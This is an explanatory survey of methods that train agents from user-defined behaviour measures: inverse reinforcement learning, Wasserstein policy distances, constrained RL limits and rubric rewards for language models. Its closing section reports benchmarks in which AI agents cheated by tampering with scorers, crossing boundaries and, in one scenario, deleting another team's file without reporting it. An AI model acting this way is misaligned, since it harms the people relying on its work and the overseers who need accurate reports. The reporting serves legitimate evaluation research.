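Inferring a reward has a particular advantage when the demonstrations contain answers but not the reasoning behind them. Cloning such answers exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to each one. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead rewards the answer and lets the model find its own reasoning. One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer beside the expert's and judges which is the expert's, or declares a tie. The policy earns reward when the critic is wrong. The critic compares pairs because a critic that sees one answer at a time ends up guessing as the policy improves, and its reward becomes noise.

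The method beat the best alternatives without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on harder mathematics. On the puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker. In poetry writing, where no checker exists, it raised the rate at which GPT-5 preferred the model's poems to the expert's by 19.1 points.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

A driver who keeps right may prefer the right lane or may be about to take the next exit. Both explanations fit the same recording, but they lead to different driving after the exit. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

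One proposal is to use rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that could explain the demonstrations. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, these rules favour rewards under which the demonstrator's action is clearly better than the next best one, and rewards that are zero in most states. The rules exclude the all-zero reward, but they don't show which explanation is true.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the assumed link between reward and behaviour. If the demonstrator is assumed to be strictly optimal, two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. A noisier demonstrator reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad the demonstrator thinks it is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that under two standard models of noisy choice,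 one of them a maximum-entropy model, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the behaviour was observed, provided the model of the demonstrator is exactly right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that observing the demonstrator in sufficiently different environments can make a reward transferable even when some ambiguity remains.

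### Wrong models of the demonstrator

People don't choose in the way these models assume. For example, they discount the future in a different pattern and are sensitive to risk, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their earlier *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they found one noisy-choice model robust to at least moderate errors of this kind, but no standard model robust to a wrong discount factor. In the 2024 paper, they found that even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

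An example with numbers shows why. Suppose every state s has an arbitrary value Φ(s), and we add 0.99 · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. With a discount factor of 0.99, the additions cancel over the whole drive except for a constant that depends on the starting state. They don't affect behaviour, so an algorithm that assumes 0.99 cannot detect them. But if the driver's real discount factor is 0.98, then 0.01 · Φ(s′) is left over at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in the left lane and zero elsewhere, each step that ends in the left lane earns a bonus of 10, enough to outweigh a reward whose other terms are all below 1. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the environment responds to actions.

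Incomplete recordings can also make the inferred reward misleading. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers doctors who acted on information missing from the medical record. Their decisions can look poor even when they were nearly optimal.

Skalse and Abate's results mainly concern the use of IRL to find out what somebody wants. For imitation, they write, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the agent copy the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is of this kind, since it doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal. But defending IRL as a way to imitate gives up much of the original claim that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. That claim holds only if the reward is the right one, and someone who wants to reuse the reward on a different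 road cannot rely on the match achieved on the first.

A better model of the demonstrator helps that user. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites several studies in which modelling human errors improved the inferred reward. But the model has to come from something other than the demonstrations themselves. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm cannot reliably learn both a person's reward and how the person falls short of it from the same behaviour just by preferring the simplest joint explanation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for small mistakes. If a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own policy would, apart from the usual error from limited data. That condition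 excludes cases in which very different rewards produce nearly identical behaviour.

Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such cases by allowing fewer reward functions. If the reward must be a weighted sum of fifteen features of the car's present situation, it can hardly include hidden bonuses that depend on the next state. The restriction helps only if the true reward is among the functions still allowed, so the accuracy of the inference depends on how well the user chose the features.

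## The case for a distance between policies that the user defines

Pacchiano and colleagues use the user's choice of features more directly. The user's embedding and cost function define a distance between any two policies, and training uses that distance to steer the agent. This doesn't require inferring which reward a demonstrator was pursuing, so it doesn't matter that many rewards would explain the same driving.

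The user can also use quantities that people can see in a recording, such as the time spent in each lane or where the car ended up. These are more informative than the weights of two networks, which are hard to relate to how they drive, or their actions, which can be misleading to compare. Two drivers might choose the same action in 99% of situations, but if the other 1% are the ones with a stopped car ahead, one may crash and the other may not.

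### Comparing two policies

The embedding turns a run into its summary. Pacchiano and colleagues use the final state, the list of actions, the total reward and the "reward-to-go", which records for each step the reward from the rest of the run. An embedding can keep a lot of detail or very little. If it counts how often a run visits each pair of state and action, two policies at distance zero must be the same policy, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. If it records only collisions, all drivers who never crash are at distance zero from one another.

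The cost function compares two summaries. It can be the absolute difference, the squared difference, or 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

The Wasserstein distance pairs up two policies' distributions of summaries as cheaply as possible:

WD(P, Q) = min over pairings of E[C(x, y)]

Here x is a summary from the first policy, y is its partner from the second, and C is the cost. If both policies have the same number of recorded drives, the lowest-cost pairing can match the drives one to one.

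Suppose the user summarises each drive by the share of it spent in the right lane, and compares two summaries by their absolute difference. Over three drives each, policy A has shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and policy B has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Pairing 0.6 with 0.6, 0.6 with 0.3 and 0.9 with 0.6 gives differences of 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the distance is their average, 0.2. If the summary instead records only collisions, and none of these drives included one, every summary is 0 and so is the distance. Each distance is correct for the summary the user chose.

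The average shares in this example are 0.7 and 0.5, which also differ by 0.2, so comparing feature expectations would give the same result. But averages can hide a difference, as with the coin-tossing driver. Suppose one policy spends half of every drive in the right lane, while another stays in that lane throughout half of its drives and outside it throughout the other half. Both average 0.5, but every drive of the second policy is 0.5 away from every drive of the first, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

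The choice of cost also affects which drives are matched. With absolute differences, A's 0.9 could be matched with B's 0.3 instead, leaving two perfect matches and the same total of 0.6. With squared differences, that single large gap adds 0.36 to the total, while the two smaller gaps together add only 0.18. A user who picks the squared cost is deciding that one very unusual drive is worse than two slightly unusual ones.

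The usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that KL is infinite for two distributions concentrated at different points, however close the points are. Under KL, a driver who always spends 60% of the time in the right lane is therefore infinitely far from both one who always spends 61% there and one who never uses it. The corresponding Wasserstein distances are 0.01 and 0.6. KL is also hard to compute when many different runs share a summary, because it requires the probability of each summary, for which there is no known formula.

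### From a distance to a reward

One number for a whole policy does not show which drives to change. For that, Pacchiano and colleagues use a second way of calculating the distance, known as the dual form. When the cost is a proper distance, such as the absolute difference, it reads:

WD(P, Q) = max over λ of E_P[λ(x)] − E_Q[λ(y)], where λ(x) − λ(y) ≤ C(x, y) for every x and y

The function λ, which Pacchiano and colleagues call a behavioural test function, gives each summary a score. The best λ gives high scores to summaries that are common under P and rare under Q, and the constraint keeps the scores of any two summaries from differing by more than the cost between them.

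Suppose an agent alternates between drives entirely in the right lane and drives entirely outside it, while the reference spends half of every drive in that lane. If x is the fraction of a drive spent in the right lane, the test function λ(x) = |x − 0.5| gives the agent an average score of 0.5 and the reference a score of 0. The difference, 0.5, is the Wasserstein distance. Subtracting this score from the agent's reward during training encourages it to drive like the reference, because each of its present drives loses 0.5 and a drive with half its time in the right lane loses nothing.

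The test function λ has to keep changing as the agent does. For policies A and B above, λ(x) = x gives the correct distance, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If A is the agent and B the reference, subtracting this score makes A use the right lane less. If the score stayed fixed, A's use of the lane would fall below B's level until A stopped using the lane. The algorithm therefore alternates between updating the test functions and updating the policy.

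Finding the exact distance is slow when there are many samples, so Pacchiano and colleagues use a smoothed version. It adds a penalty for pairings that depart far from random pairing:

smoothed WD = min over pairings of E[C(x, y)] + κ · KL(pairing, random pairing)

where κ sets the amount of smoothing. In the dual form, smoothing turns the strict limit on the scores into a steep penalty, and the two policies get separate test functions, λ₁ and λ₂. Each is a weighted sum of randomly chosen cosine waves, and training adjusts only the weights. At each step, the algorithm draws one summary x from the first policy and one summary y from the second. It then moves the scores in proportion to

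1 − exp((λ₁(x) − λ₂(y) − C(x, y)) / κ)

Suppose κ is 0.1 and the two summaries are 0.3 apart. If the scores differ by only 0.1, the expression is 0.86 and the step widens the gap between them. If they differ by 0.4, which is over the limit, the expression is −1.72 and the step narrows the gap.

Zhu and colleagues explain that smoothing generally makes a distribution's distance to itself nonzero, so training can keep changing an agent that already matches its target. Subtracting each distribution's smoothed distance to itself corrects this, but many methods, including this one, omit that step.

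The full training objective is

F(θ) = L(θ) + β · WD(P_θ, P_ref)

where θ stands for the weights of the policy network, L(θ) is the expected total reward for the task, P_θ is the agent's distribution of summaries and P_ref is the reference's. With a negative β, distance from the reference lowers the objective, so the agent is drawn towards the reference. With a positive β, distance raises the objective and drives the agent away. The size of β sets the exchange rate: at β = −10, a distance of 0.2 costs as much as two units of task reward.

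Pacchiano and colleagues illustrate the effect of β's sign with a particle that can earn its reward by reaching a goal on the left or one on the right. They train two policies at once and summarise each run by its average sideways displacement. A positive β favours policies that head for different goals and a negative β favours policies that head for the same one, whereas the task reward alone would favour neither outcome.

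### The need for a reference

Knowing that policies A and B are 0.2 apart does not tell us which is the better driver. A distance gives the agent no goal until the user chooses something for it to be near or far from. This can be a recorded demonstrator, a target the user writes down, or an earlier policy, in which case a task reward supplies the goal.

A written target makes the mathematics much simpler. If the target is a single summary, such as 60% of the time in the right lane, the Wasserstein distance matches every drive to that summary and so equals the drives' average distance from it. Policies A and B are each 0.1 away from the target, A because one drive spends too much time in the right lane and B because one spends too little. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) uses the same simplification in a proof about how far a policy's trajectories lie from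 a set of desired ones.

In this case there is no need to learn a test function, because the reward for a drive is minus its distance from the target. The user has in effect written a reward function by hand that scores whole drives instead of single moments. Test functions become useful when the target is a spread of behaviour, for example a fleet in which some cars keep right and others use the middle lane.

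### Earlier policies as the reference

The idea of steering by behaviour comes from novelty search, which Pacchiano and colleagues credit to Lehman and Stanley. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley proposed searching directly for behaviour that had not yet been produced, instead of assuming that pursuing an objective would lead to variety. This requires a description of behaviour, such as a robot's final position, which a person usually writes using knowledge of the task. Later work applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning and combined novelty with a task reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) then treated each policy as a distribution over trajectory summaries and used a distance related to the Wasserstein distance to make policies' behaviour either more alike or more different.

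Novelty helps when a reward is deceptive, meaning that the actions that first increase it later prevent further progress. Pacchiano and colleagues built two such tasks. In both, the agent loses reward at each step according to its distance from a goal, and a wall blocks the direct path. Moving straight ahead reduces this loss at first, but then the agent gets stuck at the wall. One agent was a point on a plane with 50 steps per run. The other was a simulated four-legged robot with 400 steps per run, which also had to learn to walk.

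The agent's behaviour was compared with that of its own two previous policies, and β was positive, so the agent gained by behaving differently from them. The summary was the final state for the point and the reward-to-go for the robot. Pacchiano and colleagues compared their method with a novelty method that gives each policy a single fixed summary and with a standard algorithm modified to add noise to encourage exploration. They ran five random seeds per method. Theirs was the only one that reached the goal in both tasks. Plain evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network and keep a weighted mix of the better ones, didn't even learn to walk forwards when the wall was present.

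The choice of summary affected whether the point agent got around the wall. Over five seeds, it did so with the final state and with the reward-to-go, but not with a list of every state in the run. That list was the most detailed of the three summaries, so a user cannot assume that including everything is safe.

A negative β has a different use when the reference is the previous policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used training algorithm, uses KL to limit how much each update may change the policy, because its estimates of which actions are good come from the old policy's runs. Suppose an update moves a probability of 0.1 from the right lane to either the middle lane or the far verge. If those two actions were equally likely before, the KL is the same for both updates. A Wasserstein distance measured in lane widths is 0.1 for the move to the middle lane and 0.3 for the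 move to the verge.

Pacchiano and colleagues replaced TRPO's KL limit with a Wasserstein penalty and compared the two methods on six simulated control tasks, averaging over five random seeds. The Wasserstein version did better on all six. This is stronger evidence for the distance than for user-defined behaviour, because they summarised behaviour as the list of actions, which TRPO also compares. The comparison may also have favoured the new method, since they tried three strengths for its penalty but kept the KL limit at 0.01.

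They also compared training time with that of an earlier Wasserstein method, which represents each distribution by a set of sample points. The figures are the seconds the agent took, on the same processor, to reach 90% of the best reward.

| Task | Earlier method | New method | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3,720 | 777 | 4.8 |
| Hopper: stand | 26,908 | 10,817 | 2.5 |
| Hopper: hop | 23,542 | 12,820 | 1.8 |
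| Walker: stand | 13,497 | 4,082 | 3.3 |

The gain comes from learning test functions, which the computer can do for many states in parallel. The table does not compare the new method's speed with TRPO's.

In a further test, Pacchiano and colleagues made a simulated swimming task harder by allowing evolution strategies only 80 trial changes per round. The agent learned to swim well when they added the Wasserstein term, but stayed stuck with a poor policy when they instead added any of four other measures of difference, including KL.

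Researchers have applied the same approach to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises a reward learned from people's preferences and penalises the model for diverging from a reference model. Na, Na and colleagues, in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of identical tokens and does not account for their meaning. It can penalise a shift from "car" to "automobile" as much as a shift from "car" to "banana". They use a smoothed Wasserstein penalty instead, which can depend on how similar the tokens are.

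In all of these applications, the task reward defines the goal and the distance only affects how the agent reaches it. Without the reward, an agent trained to stay close to its previous policy would do best by never changing, and an agent trained to move away from its past behaviour would accept any new behaviour, good or bad.

### A demonstrator as the reference

Pacchiano and colleagues ran one imitation experiment, described in an appendix. The demonstrator was a single trained policy for the swimming task that scored more than 360. The learner received only the reward-to-go embedding of the demonstrator's trajectory and trained by evolution strategies with a negative β. It clearly outperformed the same evolution strategies without the demonstrator.

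The experiment compares an agent that has information about a better policy with one that has none. It includes no behavioural cloning or IRL, so it can't show whether the method imitates better than they do. Training also kept the task reward. The published update multiplies the improvement in reward by 1 − β and the distance by β, so at β = −0.5 the reward has a weight of 1.5 and the distance a weight of −0.5. Even the summary consists of task rewards, so a learner that collected reward on the same schedule as the demonstrator would count as a perfect match, however it moved.

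The experiment suggests that a summary can contain enough information to be useful without the demonstrator's states or actions. Someone who doesn't want to share full recordings of their driving could in principle share only the summaries.

In other methods, the Wasserstein distance to a demonstrator supplies the whole reward, so they need a demonstration of the behaviour but no task reward. Optimal Transport Reward labelling, which Zhu and colleagues describe, pairs the states in an unlabelled run with the states in a demonstration. Each state's reward is minus its distance from the states it is paired with, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on these rewards.

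This pairing ignores the order of events. A car that slows down and then changes lanes passes through much the same states as one that changes lanes and then slows down, so the two could get similar rewards even if only one of them was safe. A variant called TemporalOT compares short stretches of behaviour instead of single moments and pairs only moments that occur at similar times in the two runs.

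A test function plays much the same role as the discriminator in adversarial IRL, but it is less likely to respond to irrelevant details such as formatting. Its input is the user's summary, so it cannot reward any detail that the summary leaves out, even an important one.

### Comparing actions in chosen situations

Pacchiano and colleagues also offer a way to compare policies without running them. The user picks a set of situations, called probe states, and records what each policy would do in each one. The summary is the situation paired with the action. If the probe states are the situations that matter to the user, a distance of zero means the two policies act alike in all of them.

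In the highway example, the user could collect 200 recorded moments in which a slow car is close ahead and ignore the rest of the drive. This would address the main objection to cloning, which is that it weights every action equally. It would also let the user check how a policy responds to dangerous situations without putting a car into them.

Comparing policies by their actions can mislead because it doesn't measure where those actions lead. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) demonstrated this in three cases, using small grid worlds. In a world with a doorway, two policies differed in very few of their actions, but one never got through to the other side. When random events mostly determined where the agent went, policies with very different actions behaved alike. When two policies differed only in places that neither could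 reach, comparing their actions still rated them as very different. Comparing the states that the policies visited gave a sensible answer in all three cases.

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two of its possible routes zigzag close to the diagonal, and another follows the edge. People would call the two diagonal routes similar, but a Wasserstein distance between actions is larger for that pair (1/2) than for a diagonal route and the edge route (1/8). A Wasserstein distance between the positions visited matches the human judgement, at 5.7 for the first pair and 11.3 for the second.

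Fu and colleagues also show that checking whether two policies visit the same states isn't enough. If two routes share no squares with a third, this check treats both as equally different from it, even if one runs right beside it. The cost between states distinguishes the two routes. In their more realistic example, from simulated football, an idle player far from the attack can take random actions that make two teams look very different without affecting the play.

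A user can guard against the doorway problem by choosing the doorway as a probe state, but only after recognising that the doorway matters. Comparing actions can still be useful. Kanervisto and colleagues tested several measures for limiting the size of training updates, in a grid world where some actions have large consequences and others have none. The action-based limit worked best overall, although a simple state-based one eventually reached the highest score.

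In *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared measures based on actions, changes of state and total reward. Policies that choose the same actions cause the same changes of state, and policies that cause the same changes of state earn the same reward, but neither statement holds in reverse. They found no measure that was best for every purpose, but the one based on changes of state was a good general choice. The measure based on reward could not distinguish between routes that earned the same amount, and it soon became uninformative as the environment grew more random.

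### Hand-written and learned embeddings

Pacchiano and colleagues used only simple hand-written embeddings and left learned ones to future work. Kanervisto and colleagues objected that it was unclear how the choice of embedding affected the paper's results. The failure of the list of states in the wall task shows that the effect can be large.

The user can read a hand-written summary and correct the cost when a ranking looks wrong, as in the highway example. Zhu and colleagues recommend using costs based on physics or on the goal where available, and rescaling the units so that no single quantity dominates. They identify a poor cost as a main cause of misleading rewards in imitation.

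Some inputs have no obvious summary. The absolute pixel-by-pixel difference between two camera images is of little use for judging whether the driving was similar. Even the distance between positions can be misleading, since two cars on opposite sides of a crash barrier are a few metres apart, but one may need several minutes to reach the other. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) therefore learns an embedding that reflects how the environment moves from state to state, and measures the distance to a demonstrator in that embedding.

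Kanervisto and colleagues use a method borrowed from speaker recognition to learn a summary of all the states a policy visits. They pool the states from many policies and fit a set of overlapping clusters to them. For each policy, they then shift the cluster centres towards the states it visited. The list of shifted centres is the policy's summary, and policies whose centres lie close together count as similar. Nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the behaviour distinguish the policies.

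Kanervisto and colleagues compared this learned summary with a hand-written one, the agent's final position, in a novelty search with a wall like the one Pacchiano and colleagues used. Over ten repetitions, both summaries got the agent past the wall. The final position did slightly better, though not significantly, and it suited the task unusually well because moving away from earlier end points is a good way to get around a wall. The learned summary needs many fresh runs of each policy, and Kanervisto and colleagues did not yet consider it practical for limiting updates during training.

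Learning the embedding also means that the user no longer decides what counts as similar. On the highway, clusters fitted to every recorded moment would mostly describe lanes and gaps between cars, since even the nasty driver spends little time in collisions. A user who cares most about collisions would have to increase their weight by hand. The method of Kanervisto and colleagues gives the user some control, because it can work on any information stored about a run, such as a robot's coordinates in a maze. The user can then pick the quantities and leave only the summarising to the algorithm.

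## The case for stating target behaviour without a demonstrator

A user who has a measure of behaviour can write down its target values without needing a demonstrator. Suppose a video-game designer wants a computer-controlled character to cross a map while facing a landmark 90% of the time and almost never stepping in lava. There may be no recording of anyone playing that way, and making one would be tedious, but the designer's description already contains the target values.

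Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to train directly on such numbers while working at the game company Ubisoft. The designer writes an indicator for each event, a function that equals 1 at any step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its average over many steps is the share of time the event takes up, so the designer can set a limit as a percentage. "Facing the landmark at least 90% of the time" becomes "facing away at most 10% of the time". Training then looks for the policy that solves

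maximise J(π), subject to cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

where J is the expected total reward for the task, cₖ is the rate of event k and dₖ is its limit. The designer still has to write the task reward, but it can be simple. Here it was 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small bonus for getting closer.

### One limit worked by hand

The algorithm turns each limit into a penalty. At every step where event k happens, the agent loses λₖ, a number called a multiplier. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

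λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η · (cₖ − dₖ))

The penalty grows while the event occurs more often than the limit allows and shrinks when it occurs less often. The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes.

Suppose the highway car earns 1 for each step in the right lane and may collide in at most 1% of steps. Two policies are available, both from the earlier invented example. One ignores traffic, which keeps it in the right lane 100% of the time with 6% of steps in collisions. The other swerves off the road to avoid cars, so it never collides but is in the right lane only 74% of the time. After the penalty, the first earns 1 − 0.06λ per step and the second earns 0.74. With η = 20 and λ starting at zero, training goes like this:

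| Round | λ | Ignoring traffic earns | Swerving earns | Better policy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.740 | Ignore traffic | +1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.760 | 0.740 | Ignore traffic | +1.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.700 | 0.740 | Swerve | −0.2 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 0.736 | 0.740 | Swerve | −0.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.748 | 0.740 | Ignore traffic | +1.0 |
| 11 | 5.2 | 0.688 | 0.740 | Swerve | −0.2 |

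From round 10 on, the car ignores traffic in one round out of six, so it collides in 1% of steps on average, which is exactly the limit. The agent uses the whole limit because colliding lets it spend more time in the right lane. A user who wants no collisions has to set the limit to 0.

No fixed penalty would produce this result, because any λ below 4.33 gives 6% collisions and any λ above it gives none. The solution is a random mixture of the two policies. Roy and colleagues note that problems with limits can require policies that choose at random.

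The update is nearly the same as the one in maximum entropy IRL, which moves each feature's weight by the demonstrator's average for that feature minus the learner's. Here a number from the user replaces the demonstrator's average. The best argument for doing without demonstrations is that they add nothing to the calculation if the features are fixed and the user can state an achievable average for each.

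### Limits compared with hand-tuned weights

The usual alternative is to choose the penalties by hand and keep them fixed. Roy and colleagues tested this on a navigation task in a small environment called Arena. They tried seven values for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

With one requirement, facing the landmark, all seven agents complied and many also navigated well. With a second, staying out of lava 99% of the time, only two of 49 agents were good. With a third, not running out of energy, none of the 343 agents met all the requirements and reliably reached the goal. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled engineer would search for weights less blindly than a grid search does. But training with multipliers includes this search in a single run.

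The method needed two changes before it could handle many limits at once. The first addresses a problem with limits that take a long time to meet: their multipliers keep growing in the meantime. Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible limit, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew until training collapsed. They fixed this by rescaling the weights on the main reward and all the penalties to add up to 1.

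Rescaling creates a new problem because several unmet limits can take almost all of the weight. With five limits, the agent learned to satisfy them but never learned to reach the goal. The second repair adds a limit requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of runs. While the agent falls short, the multiplier for this limit keeps rising, and the algorithm also applies that multiplier to the main reward.

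With both repairs, the agent met all five limits in Arena and reached the goal. Roy and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps and averaged over five random seeds. They then moved to OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. Training there took up to 50 million steps, and the agent again met its targets:

| Target | Arena | OpenWorld |
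|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 99% of runs | at least 80% of runs |
| Faces away from the landmark | at most 10% of steps | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Below minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | not used |

These are good results for events that a game engine can detect exactly. But the limits apply to averages, so a character that stood in lava for the whole of one run in every hundred would still meet the 1% limit.

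### Asking for more or less of a quality

Many users could not say what percentage they want, but they can say that a taxi should change lanes more gently. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, built a system that accepts this kind of request. For lane changes, the passenger can ask the car to steer more or less sharply, and to leave more or less distance between itself and the following car when it starts to move over.

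Somebody first has to teach the system what the words mean. For two qualities, this takes about 200 recorded clips, ordered by how strongly each one shows each quality. The agent's developers would normally supply the orderings, and a network learns from them to score each clip on each quality. The difference between two clips' scores determines the probability that the first shows more of the quality, so a score 1 point higher corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

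A second network learns a reward function that takes target scores as an input, without further human labels. The system uses one clip's scores as the target and trains the function to give a higher reward to whichever of two other clips has scores closer to it. When a passenger asks for gentler steering, the system lowers the target for sharpness and shows the resulting lane change. Further requests narrow the target's range, as in a binary search.

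In the terms used for behaviour measures, the list of scores is the embedding, the straight-line distance between two lists is the cost, and the target scores are the reference. The embedding is learned, but people chose and named each of its dimensions, so the user can still understand what it compares.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with nine qualities in total. Each task had 20 target behaviours that did not appear in the clips. They compared the method with that of Christiano and colleagues, in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two clips. For lane changes, the new method reached 19 of the 20 targets after an average of four requests. Picking between clips reached all 20 but took an average of 162 choices. For a simulated snake, the new method reached 17 targets and the older one only one, even with up to 500 choices allowed.

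The experiment used hand-coded scores to judge whether a behaviour was close enough to its target, so it does not show that passengers would be satisfied. The method also did worse near the extremes. For example, when the sharpness of steering was very low, it could not increase the distance to the following car.

This approach needs no demonstrator of the wanted behaviour, but it still needs recordings of varied behaviour. Guan and colleagues produced theirs using scripted motions and policies trained on carefully designed rewards. For a real car, the recordings could come from existing driving datasets.

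### Rubrics for language models

A simple program can detect few events in a language model's output. The equivalent of an indicator is a written criterion, such as "recommends a safe dose", and another language model decides whether the response meets it. A list of such criteria is called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions.

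One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the formula and recommending about 150 units. The three important ones are explaining why the first dose is partial, showing the steps and using the patient's data. One is optional, and the last covers the pitfall of ignoring the danger of correcting too fast. One version of the method gives these four categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so this rubric's weights add up to 5.3. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by 5.3.

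Suppose one response recommends 150 units and explains the caution, but shows no calculation. It gets 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6 points, for a reward of 0.49. Another applies the formula, uses the patient's data and meets the optional criterion, but recommends all 780 units. It gets 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.38. In training, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and those with rewards above the group's average become more likely. If the average is 0.44, the cautious response becomes more likely and the dangerous one less likely.

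But a response that recommends five times the safe dose still gets more than a third of the marks, because small merits can make up for a serious fault in a weighted sum. A limit of the kind Roy and colleagues use would prevent this. A second version leaves the weighing to the grader, which reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, beating training on a grader's mark without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

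In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. This included a direct comparison with imitation:

| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by copying | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A grader's mark for agreement with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
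| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The model trained on human-written rubrics scored more than 14 percentage points higher on HealthBench than one trained to copy experts, and its training required no sample answers. However, HealthBench also scores responses by rubric, which gives this method an advantage, because a model that copies experts cannot learn which points earn marks. The improvement on multiple-choice questions is better evidence that the model learned something general from rubrics, but it is smaller.

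The last row weakens the case for replacing demonstrations altogether. A model that saw reference answers wrote better rubrics than one that did not, by 3.9 points. The trained model never copied these answers, but they helped determine what to measure. Generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place such methods on a scale from general to specific, with a constitution (a fixed set of principles for every request) at one end and a rubric for a single question at the other. They describe the constitution as a probability distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the request, and the rubric as that distribution updated on the request. The limits on lava and speed are close to the constitutional end, and the bicarbonate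 rubric is at the specific end. They also find rubric-like criteria in the published training reports of several large models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, although the documentation is often partial.

The survey also identifies a problem that counting lava steps does not have. A criterion's meaning can shift during training while its wording stays the same, even if the model doesn't try to game it. "Factually accurate" means something different for a model that is usually wrong than for one that is usually right. In one system that updates its own rubrics, "ensure mathematical accuracy" turned into a statement of the correct answer and its derivation. Shan and Shao propose rescoring a fixed set of responses at intervals and checking how well the new scores correlate with the originals, though nobody has yet validated this check.

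### Behaviour rates as a test

Researchers can also use an indicator to compare finished agents. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published such rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

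Testing these agents for cheating required a definition of cheating but no demonstrations of honest work. As Faisal describes it, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a test of hacking skills by Britain's AI Safety Institute that also counted workarounds that departed from a set solution path. All five models in that test tried to cheat. Rates from the two tests are not comparable because the tests count different events.

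An average over scenarios also hides where the cheating happened. An agent that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others has an average rate of 4%, the same as an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A user who plans to deploy the first agent needs to know which scenario it cheats in.

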